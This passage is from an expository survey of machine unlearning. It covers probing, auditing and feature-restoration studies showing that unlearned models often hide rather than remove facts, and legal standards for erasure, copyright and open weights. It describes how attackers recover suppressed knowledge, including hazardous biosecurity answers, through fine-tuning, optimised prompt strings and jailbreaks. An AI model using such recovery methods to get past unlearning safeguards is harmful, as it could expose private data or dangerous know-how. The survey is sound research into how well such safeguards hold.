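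The model's output layer is also a matrix, $M$, which turns the last activations into logits. A probe can succeed where the output layer fails because the two may read different directions. Suppose the model encodes the year as an amount $a$ along a direction $v$, so that the logits are $M h_0 + a M v$, where $h_0$ is the rest of the activations. If every entry of $Mv$ is the same, changing $a$ shifts all the logits equally and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) calls $v$ an $\varepsilon$-insensitive direction if the entries of $Mv$ are all within $\varepsilon$ of a common value. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $a$ equal to 0, 1, 2 or 3 for the four years, no token's probability can vary by more than about 6% from one year to another. A probe that reads $v$ would still get the year right nearly every time, as long as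 the noise in $a$ is small.

Training on the output also produces little gradient along such a direction. The gradient of the loss with respect to $h$ is $M^\top g$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the logits, so its component along $v$ is $g \cdot Mv$. The entries of $g$ sum to zero for gradient ascent, for NPO and for both KL losses with a uniform target, because adding a constant to every logit changes none of these losses. The component is therefore zero if the entries of $Mv$ are all equal. A real model may have no direction that meets this condition exactly, because its vocabulary is much larger than the dimension of its activation vectors, but the component is still close to zero for a direction that nearly meets it. Neither kind of objective specifically targets information stored this way, although changes to the earlier layers may disturb it.

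### Two controls

The prompt contains Aidan Li's name, so the activations identify Li even in a model that knows nothing else about him. A probe can use this to memorise the answers it is trained on. A linear probe on activation vectors of 4,096 numbers can usually fit any labels for a few hundred people. If the evaluator trains the probe on some wordings of each question and tests it on others, the probe may score well just by matching names to years.

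An evaluator can check whether a high score comes from the probe rather than the model by giving each person a random year and training the same kind of probe on those labels. If it predicts the random years about as well as the real ones, the score comes from the probe. Testing a probe on facts it wasn't trained on avoids this problem. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fits its probes only to sequences built from retained rules and tests them on deleted rules. This works only if the model represents retained and deleted rules in the same way, so a low score may mean only that the encodings differ.

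The other control is to run the same probe on a retrained model. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) did this in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* with image classifiers that had unlearned whole classes. The table shows how often a linear probe on the last layer's features recognised the forgotten classes. The models' own outputs had an accuracy of at most 1% on those classes after either unlearning or retraining.

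| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 94.0% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| Retrained | 77.4% | 85.2% | 30.4% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| NegGrad+ (gradient ascent with a retain term) | 67.1% | 67.2% | 54.7% |

On one CIFAR-100 task, the probe scored 79% on an unlearned model whose output accuracy was zero, but it scored even higher on a model that had never seen the forgotten class. The 79% is therefore not clear evidence of hiding. Features that separate the other classes evidently separate this one too, and the probe's training supplies the missing label. The Tiny-ImageNet results are better evidence, since both unlearned models scored at least 24 points above the retrained one. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports probe accuracies of 70 to 83% on CIFAR-10 for four methods with almost no accuracy at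 the output. Some of these are above the 77.4% that Gao and colleagues found for retraining, and some are below it.

Random birthdays should provide a cleaner control. A retrained model has no basis for predicting a held-out person's birth year, so a probe on its activations should score at chance.

### Probes on language models

In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the next token in TOFU's retain set, then applied it to the forget set, so the probes weren't trained on the forgotten answers. They compared unlearning methods at the settings where forgetting came closest to a retrained model's.

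The probe recovered the fewest tokens after their own method, PINT, which trains the final-layer activations to be statistically independent of the next token. If that independence were complete, no probe on that layer, linear or not, could do better than guessing from how common each token is. They also prove that the share of forgotten tokens the model predicts correctly can exceed a guessing baseline by at most $C\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}$, where HSIC is their measure of dependence and $C$ depends on how smoothly the model's predictions vary with its activations. Training lowers HSIC but doesn't control $C$, although in their experiments $C$ never grew enough to cancel the reduction in HSIC.

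Reisizadeh and colleagues used a more powerful probe that can write whole answers. For each layer, they trained a copy of the model's output matrix on 80% of the forget-set material and tested it on the rest. For example, when asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, Llama-2-7B answered 2004 after NPO, but the probe on layer 28 produced the right year, 2005.

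Across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the probes usually recovered more than the models' outputs revealed. It is less certain how much of this information came from the models rather than from the probes' training data. A random split would put the same fictitious TOFU authors in both training and testing, a problem Feng and colleagues raised about relearning tests. The main comparison doesn't include a retrained model, which is needed to measure this effect.

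### An audit based on shared information

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, by Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, does include a retrained model. Let $Y$ be 1 if an example belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise, and let $B$ and $U$ be its activations before and after unlearning. The audit splits what each set of activations reveals about $Y$ into a shared part and a part of its own:

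$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{only }B} + I_{\text{shared}}, \qquad I(Y;U) = I_{\text{only }U} + I_{\text{shared}}$$

Goel and colleagues call $I_{\text{only }B}$ "unlearned knowledge" and $I_{\text{shared}}$ "residual knowledge". To estimate residual knowledge, they train separate linear probes on $B$ and $U$ to predict $Y$, and penalise disagreement between the probes. The more accurately the probes predict $Y$ while agreeing, the more information about $Y$ is shared by $B$ and $U$. The estimate is a lower bound, so a high value is stronger evidence that knowledge remains than a low value is that it was removed.

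These results are for an 8B Llama model on TOFU. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference.

| Model | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
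| Retrained | 1.00 | not given | 0.002 |

All five unlearned models passed TOFU's statistical test, yet their residual knowledge ranged from 0.08 to 0.41 bits. The ranking by residual knowledge was almost the same for Gemma and Qwen models. Residual knowledge also correlated with the success of two attacks, brief fine-tuning and removing a direction from the activations, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.71. For a standard test of whether an example was in the training data, the correlations were 0.24 to 0.51.

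The audit is good evidence that gradient ascent leaves traces of the forget set in the activations, but only indirect evidence about whether they still carry the facts, because $Y$ records membership in the forget set, not anyone's birth year.

### Restoring features with sparse autoencoders

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) edited the activations, instead of reading them, to see whether the forgotten answer came back. They define deletion as removing a class's representations from all layers, and suppression as masking them at the output while the intermediate layers still encode them.

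The researchers took a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, pretrained on the large ImageNet-21K collection, and fine-tuned it on ten classes of images. They applied 12 unlearning methods, including retraining, to make it forget birds in CIFAR-10 or gas pumps in ImageNette. To analyze its activations, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. They picked the 20 features (CIFAR-10) or 40 features (ImageNette) that best identified the forgotten class. Removing these features from the original model lowered its accuracy on that class by 83 to 99 points and changed its accuracy on other classes by less than one point.

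To restore a feature $j$ in the unlearned model, they replaced its value with

$$\hat{h}_j = h^{\text{unl}}_j + \alpha\,\big(h^{\text{orig}}_j - h^{\text{unl}}_j\big)$$

and ran the remaining layers as usual. With $\alpha = 1$, the feature would return to its value in the original model. They used $\alpha = 10$, so a feature with a value of 2 in the original model and 0 in the unlearned one would become 20. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class after restoration. Before it, accuracy was zero for all five methods, except for 6% with SCRUB on CIFAR-10.

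| Method | CIFAR-10, layer 8 | CIFAR-10, layer 10 | ImageNette, layer 8 | ImageNette, layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the other classes | 95.7% | 99.4% | 43.4% | 99.0% |
| Random labels | 100% | 100% | 4.3% | 99.8% |
| AdvNegGrad (based on gradient ascent) | 100% | 100% | 1.0% | 82.0% |
| SCRUB | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 95.9% |
| EU-K (resets whole layers) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At layer 10, eight of the 12 methods exceeded 80% on both datasets. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the targeted information, while EU-K deletes it. They attribute the retrained model's high score to features it kept from ImageNet-21K.

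That score has another possible explanation. The restored values come from the original model, which recognises birds, so the edit supplies the signal that the test is meant to detect. A high score shows that the later layers can still turn this signal into the answer "bird", but not that the unlearned model still produces it. If the unlearned model's features at that layer were fully intact, $h^{\text{orig}}_j - h^{\text{unl}}_j$ would be zero, the edit would change nothing, and the test would count the class as deleted. EU-K's zeros could arise this way if the layers it resets come after the ones that the researchers edited.

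The results cover only vision transformers that forget a whole class of images, and Jang and colleagues leave language models to future work. The closest parallel in language models is *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), which estimates a steering vector (a shift to add to the activations) using authors from the retain set, so the vector can't supply the forgotten authors' facts. Adding it in the middle and later layers recovered over half of the performance the model had lost on the English forget set. This is stronger evidence than the image results for the general claim that unlearning hides facts rather than removing them.

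### How a network can silence an output and keep the feature

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied hiding in a network small enough that every contribution can be traced. The network compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, with a ReLU at each output that turns negative values into zero. The researchers trained it to stop outputting one feature, B, while still outputting the other 15. In the main experiment, the network represented another feature, A, in exactly the opposite direction to B.

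They first kept the encoder (the compressing part) fixed. As an invented example, suppose that when B has strength $m$, its output before the ReLU is $0.5m - 0.6$. For strengths between 0.2 and 1, this value is between −0.5 and −0.1, so the ReLU always outputs zero, even though the value still rises with B. Only the constant −0.6, called a bias, keeps the output at zero. When the researchers restored the bias from before unlearning, the AUC for detecting B rose from 0.505 to 0.815.

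Another repair, which replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, also made the output larger but failed as a detector. In the invented example, A alone gives $-0.5m - 0.6$, whose absolute value is at least 0.7, while B alone gives at most 0.5. The repaired output is therefore larger for A than for B, and the measured AUC was 0.159. A restoration test should therefore include inputs without the forgotten feature. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, that would mean checking whether the same edit makes the model call a ship a bird.

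When the encoder could also change, the feature itself weakened. The length of B's vector in the encoder fell from 0.2000 to 0.0023, restoring the bias no longer helped (AUC 0.501), and a linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.511. Training only the other 15 outputs was enough to shrink the vector to 0.0025. B was statistically independent of the other features, so its contribution acted as noise in their reconstructions, and shrinking it reduced their error. When the researchers set B to zero in the training inputs, the vector kept its full length.

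A probe made of decision trees, which can pick up nonlinear patterns, still detected the weakened feature with an AUC of 0.718, down from 0.931 before unlearning. A small amount of noise in the activations lowered the AUC to 0.506.

Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave the same way. If language models do, ordinary training on the retain set would not reliably erode a fact, because retained examples seldom mention it. Such training is closer to the run in which B was always zero.

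### Matching the retrained model's features

A low probe score can also mean that unlearning destroyed too much. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) distinguishes features that the retrained model has but the unlearned model lacks from features that only the unlearned model has.

They prove that such differences matter even when two models give identical outputs. One training step on the output layer, using example $x_i$, changes the prediction for $x$ in proportion to $h(x) \cdot h(x_i)$, so if this product differs between the models, their outputs can differ after a single step. They also construct a case where the original model relies on a shortcut, but a model retrained without a tiny share of the data learns a feature the original never had, so unlearning would have to add a feature as well as remove one.

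In their main experiment, the researchers used each of eight methods to unlearn 20% of CIFAR-100 from a small vision transformer. They then froze each model's features and trained a new output layer to recognise flowers. The retrained model reached 90.3% accuracy and the original 89.7%, but a model unlearned with random labels reached only 75.5%. Models that lacked more of the retrained model's features tended to be less accurate. For one method, SalUn, restoring the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy, while adding random ones did not. These results, too, cover only image classifiers.

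### When activations look clean but the weights do not

RMU had the lowest residual knowledge in the audit, and Li and colleagues' own linear probes also found little after RMU. Yet retraining on other facts brought back most of what it had hidden. Shkabrii and colleagues' analysis of its loss helps explain why. For $m$ forget-set activations $z_j$ with average $\bar z$, each of $d$ numbers, the loss is

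$$\frac{1}{md}\sum_j \|z_j - cu\|^2 = \frac{1}{d}\|\bar z - cu\|^2 + \frac{1}{md}\sum_j \|z_j - \bar z\|^2$$

where $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets its length. The first term moves the average activation to $cu$, and the second makes all the activations alike. If both reached zero, Aidan Li's question would produce the same vector as every other forget-set question, and no probe at that layer could find his birth year. But the reference implementation changes only one matrix in each of layers 5 to 7. Every other weight keeps its original value, including any that store the fact, and only the activations that would normally retrieve it are missing.

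Reisizadeh and colleagues' generative probe did find leaks after RMU. On WMDP's biosecurity questions, the RMU model had lower multiple-choice accuracy than the NPO model (31.2% against 42.5%), but the probe recovered considerably more information from the RMU model's activations. A negative result therefore applies only to the kind of probe, layer and prompts that the evaluator tried.

Making the activations alike can also damage related facts. Shkabrii and colleagues taught a small Llama model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then had it unlearn the occupations of 256 of them. RMU cut accuracy on those 256 people's majors from 99% to 19%, while PINT kept it at 97%.

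### Activations after uniform-target training

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* describes a uniform output as "thorough erasure". The gradient argument above gives no reason to expect such erasure, and no published study seems to have probed a language model that unlearned individual facts with maximum entropy, PDU, PALU or BLADE.

The nearest evidence concerns skills rather than facts. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 21 tasks with two possible answers to each question. To make it forget a task, they trained it further on random answers, picked again in every pass through the data, which amounts to training it to give both options equal probability. On some tasks, the flattening didn't carry over to new questions. For example, the model still answered 86% correctly on ARC Easy, a set of school science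 questions. On others, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, its answers to new questions became close to random. Even then, a linear probe on its activations could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

The experiment is fairly direct evidence that flattening a model's output can leave its activations largely intact. But it used two answers instead of a whole vocabulary, and a skill that draws on many weights may survive flattening when a single fact would not.

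Experiments that train image classifiers on random labels suggest the same conclusion, although this training matches a uniform target only if the labels are spread evenly over the classes and the model doesn't memorise them. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the probe scored higher after random-label training than after retraining by 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 points on Tiny-ImageNet, but 6 points lower on CIFAR-100. Jeon and colleagues estimated how much each layer's activations revealed about whether an image belonged to the forget set. After random-label training, the estimates stayed close to the original model's, whereas SCRUB brought them close to a retrained model's.

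## When is it enough that the model does not state the fact?

Relearning and probing tests often show that a model still holds a fact it no longer states. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the developer needed to achieve. Yoon and colleagues take the strict side in a dispute about this, and want researchers to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for matching a model retrained without the forget set. Other aims would get other names, such as suppression, editing or alignment.

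In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, a developer trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by another company's model. The training makes the developer's model better at mathematics in general. Later, the developer has to make the model unlearn the solutions. If it stops reproducing them but keeps the improvement, it passes any test that only checks whether it reproduces the solutions. But a model retrained without the solutions would lack the improvement, so the unlearning has failed by their definition.

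### Which aims count as unlearning?

Many requests to forget something don't specify any training data. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Forgetting Stephen King could mean forgetting his life, his books or the films based on them. Until somebody decides, retraining can't settle the matter, because nobody knows which documents to leave out. Yoon and colleagues consider such aims valuable but classify them as questions of policy.

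Since "unlearning" is already in wide use, researchers could instead add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise if each qualifier comes with a stated guarantee and a baseline to test it against. That leaves little to argue about in the word itself, and the harder question is which guarantee a given application needs.

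### Objections to the retrained model as the standard

In many products, the danger is that users will extract private data or unsafe instructions. If they can't, the developer may have no reason to care what the weights contain. Yoon and colleagues agree that non-disclosure is often enough when the aim is only to control outputs. They argue that a developer needs the stronger standard, a match with a retrained model, to remove derived abilities like the mathematical one or to make forgetting survive later changes.

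Matching a model retrained without the forget set is a convincing standard for derived abilities, since that model lacks whatever only the forget set could teach, but it is less convincing for later changes. Yoon and colleagues allow researchers to measure the match on outputs, but Lee and colleagues found that two models with nearly identical outputs can relearn a forgotten ability at very different speeds, so matching outputs is not sufficient. A match is not necessary either, because a model that had lost more than a retrained one would also resist recovery. To survive later changes, unlearning has to remove the fact from the weights or make it very hard to recover.

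Another objection is that retraining a very large model is often prohibitively expensive, and the developer may no longer have the original data. Yoon and colleagues reply that the goal is still distinct even if it is difficult, so developers should either name a proxy for the retrained model or say that they are aiming at something else. This settles what to call a method, but it doesn't help much with a deletion request. An earlier checkpoint can't serve as the proxy if the fact appears throughout the pretraining data.

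The retrained model may also be the wrong target, because it can still give the fact if other documents contain it. Yoon and colleagues reply that a correctly unlearned model should then be able to answer too, using authorised data. But data outside the forget set isn't automatically authorised. Suppose Aidan Li asks a company to delete his year of birth, and the company removes one of three web pages that mention it. The retrained model may still answer 1965, so the company could match that standard exactly without giving Li what he asked for.

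Ren and colleagues question whether current methods can remove knowledge from a model. Training spreads knowledge across millions or billions of parameters, and no theory guarantees that reversing the loss undoes this. They add that there is no conclusive way to check, either. In practice, they think suppression may be sufficient, and even preferable, if the model no longer reproduces the knowledge "under expected usage conditions". However, attackers don't keep to expected usage. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge by adding optimised strings to the prompts, without access to the model's parameters.

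Deeb and Roger test for removal, but they acknowledge that making the information hard to access could, in principle, be enough for safety. They aim for removal because it is hard to measure how difficult the information is to access. Developers tend to overestimate how well a model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its restrictions), since attacks they haven't tried may still work. Those attacks can't recover the information if the weights don't hold it.

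Deeb and Roger also match each test to a threat. Direct prompting estimates how often ordinary users will come across the information by accident. Relearning time measures how easily an attacker could make the model useful again for the forgotten task. Retraining on independent facts tests whether attackers could recover information they don't already have.

### Access to the model in three cases

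The guarantee a developer needs therefore depends on who has access to the model and whether the information is secret. The first two cases in the table are for models whose weights the provider keeps private.

| Case | Who can query the model | Who can change the weights | What avoidance could reveal | Guarantee needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure of personal data | Any user | The provider, and customers if it offers fine-tuning | The fact, and that the person asked for erasure | Removal where proportionate, otherwise robust non-disclosure that looks like ignorance |
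| Copyrighted text | Any user | The provider, and customers if it offers fine-tuning | Little about a published text, but perhaps that the model trained on it | No output that infringes the protected expression |
| Hazardous knowledge in public weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Anyone who downloads the model | The right answer, if there are few options | No more help to an attacker than a model that never had the knowledge |

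### A request to erase personal data

Article 17 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on several grounds. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, lists them in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. For example, the organisation may no longer need the data for its original purpose, or may have processed it unlawfully. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims. Article 17 doesn't mention AI models, so a request about a model's weights depends on whether they contain personal data.

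In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to output them. Under the opinion, regulators should treat a model as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from the model or obtain them through queries. Regulators should consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. They decide case by case and may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use.

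This test for anonymity does not require removal, because traces may remain if nobody is reasonably likely to recover them. But a model does not pass just because it doesn't state the information. The EDPB notes that measures applied to outputs may not reduce the risk of direct extraction, and that withstanding test attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Regulators can order a company that trained a model on personal data unlawfully to erase the data or, where proportionate, the whole model.

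*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), by France's data-protection regulator, CNIL, explains how the right to erasure applies to models that aren't anonymous. CNIL considers retraining the most effective response because it can erase data from the model itself. Where retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL recommends filtering the system's outputs, if the organisation can show that users can't get around the filters. It describes unlearning research as promising but names retraining and filtering as the two main techniques.

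CNIL gives examples of how to weigh cost against harm. If a public figure asks a company to erase them from a large language model that draws on many public sources, the company may in principle refuse because retraining would cost so much. But if an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, the company must in principle offer a solution. CNIL warns that companies may have to grant requests they can refuse today if unlearning improves. (This guidance predates any changes from the Digital Omnibus, a package that includes GDPR amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The law firm Osborne Clarke marks them in *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025).)

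Under CNIL's guidance, hiding a fact can be enough, but only as a fallback. Bogen and colleagues point to a precedent for accepting this, a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove search results in the relevant countries, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. They add that suppressing outputs may not remedy a complaint that a company trained on someone's data without consent.

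The way a model avoids an answer also matters. If a filter blocks every sentence about Aidan Li, users can infer that he objected. CNIL therefore prefers general rules that stop a model from outputting personal data, rather than a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights. Similarly, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) warn in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* that an observer may be able to infer what a developer unlearned, even when none of the knowledge is retrievable. *ForgetMark* (2026) uses this effect to prove who owns a model. It unlearns a few chosen answers, and their unusually low probabilities serve as a fingerprint.

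To protect Li, the model should respond to his name as it would to a stranger's, which a uniform output doesn't do.

Even retraining can expose the deleted data if the old model remains available. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that uses a model's outputs from before and after exact unlearning to extract the deleted data. In the earlier example, the probability of 1965 was 0.90 before unlearning and 0.20 in the retrained model. If other people's birth years kept roughly the same probabilities, comparing the two models would reveal whose record the company removed and what it contained. CNIL advises providers to encourage recipients of older versions to delete or replace them, but a provider that has published its weights can't ensure that everyone does.

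### Copyrighted text

US copyright protects an author's expression, not the facts or ideas in it. A model made to unlearn a news article for copyright reasons can still state what happened, as long as it doesn't reproduce the article's wording too closely. Bogen and colleagues explain that courts ask whether an output is "substantially similar" to the protected expression, and that copying may still be lawful as fair use, for instance in a parody. No program can fully determine substantial similarity or fair use, so a filter will miss some infringing outputs and block some lawful ones.

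Matching a retrained model doesn't solve this problem, because a model trained without any unlicensed images may still infringe copyright. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Some of those pictures are personal photographs that show Mickey Mouse, and the model can still generate images that a court might find substantially similar to the character.

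A company might also want to use a retrained model as evidence. Independent creation is a defence to infringement, so if a model trained without an author's book still produced a similar passage, the company could argue that the book didn't cause the similarity. Bogen and colleagues reject this reasoning because the remaining data may contain other copies of the book or works based on it. If the retrained model didn't produce a similar passage, that would also be weak evidence that the book caused the similarity, since two training runs on the same data can produce different outputs by chance.

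A model that avoids a published text reveals little about its contents, because anyone can read the original, but it may reveal something about the company. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* that unlearning leaves detectable traces in a model's outputs, even when the prompts are unrelated to the forgotten material. Such traces might lead an author to suspect that the company had something to remove, but they don't identify the author's book.

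Controlling a model's outputs is a suitable guarantee when the complaint is about outputs. It doesn't address a complaint about copies made during training, which fair use may or may not protect. Hiding the text also wouldn't be enough if a court decided that the weights themselves were an infringing copy, a question Bogen and colleagues leave aside.

### Hazardous knowledge in public weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control how people run the model. Users can leave out any filter, fine-tune the model, round its weights or edit its activations. For public weights, harmful knowledge is more likely to need strong guarantees of removal than data covered by data-protection law. Ren and colleagues suggest instead that data-protection law may demand such guarantees, while filtering harmful knowledge may need only output-level suppression. CNIL accepts filters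 for some erasure requests, but nobody can force a filter on someone who has downloaded a model. In Łucki and colleagues' experiment, training on a handful of unrelated examples restored most of an RMU model's score on biosecurity questions.

Avoidance is also riskier here because an attacker can see every logit. If the model always ranks the right answer last, the attacker can discover this by testing a few questions with known answers.

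A retrained model isn't clearly the right standard either. Yoon and colleagues note that a request to forget bomb-making could cover only step-by-step instructions or a broad range of chemistry. Even with a precise forget set, a model might work out the missing information from the material that remains. Bogen and colleagues give the example of synthesising toxic molecules, where deleting documents can't target a concept the model has inferred from many of them. An unlearned model could therefore match the retrained one perfectly and still be dangerous.

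Complete removal may be more than safety requires. An attacker could instead take a model that never had the knowledge and teach it from other sources. If recovering the knowledge from the unlearned weights takes as much data, computation and skill, those weights give the attacker no advantage, even if some information remains in them.

The developer has to estimate how much effort an attack would take, even for attacks that nobody has invented yet. The provider of a hosted model can add a filter when someone finds a new attack, but a developer can't recall published weights. This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence of removal before releasing weights than before hosting the same model. If the developer can't produce that evidence, it is safer to withhold the weights or retrain without the dangerous material, though Deeb and Roger consider retraining impractical for large models.
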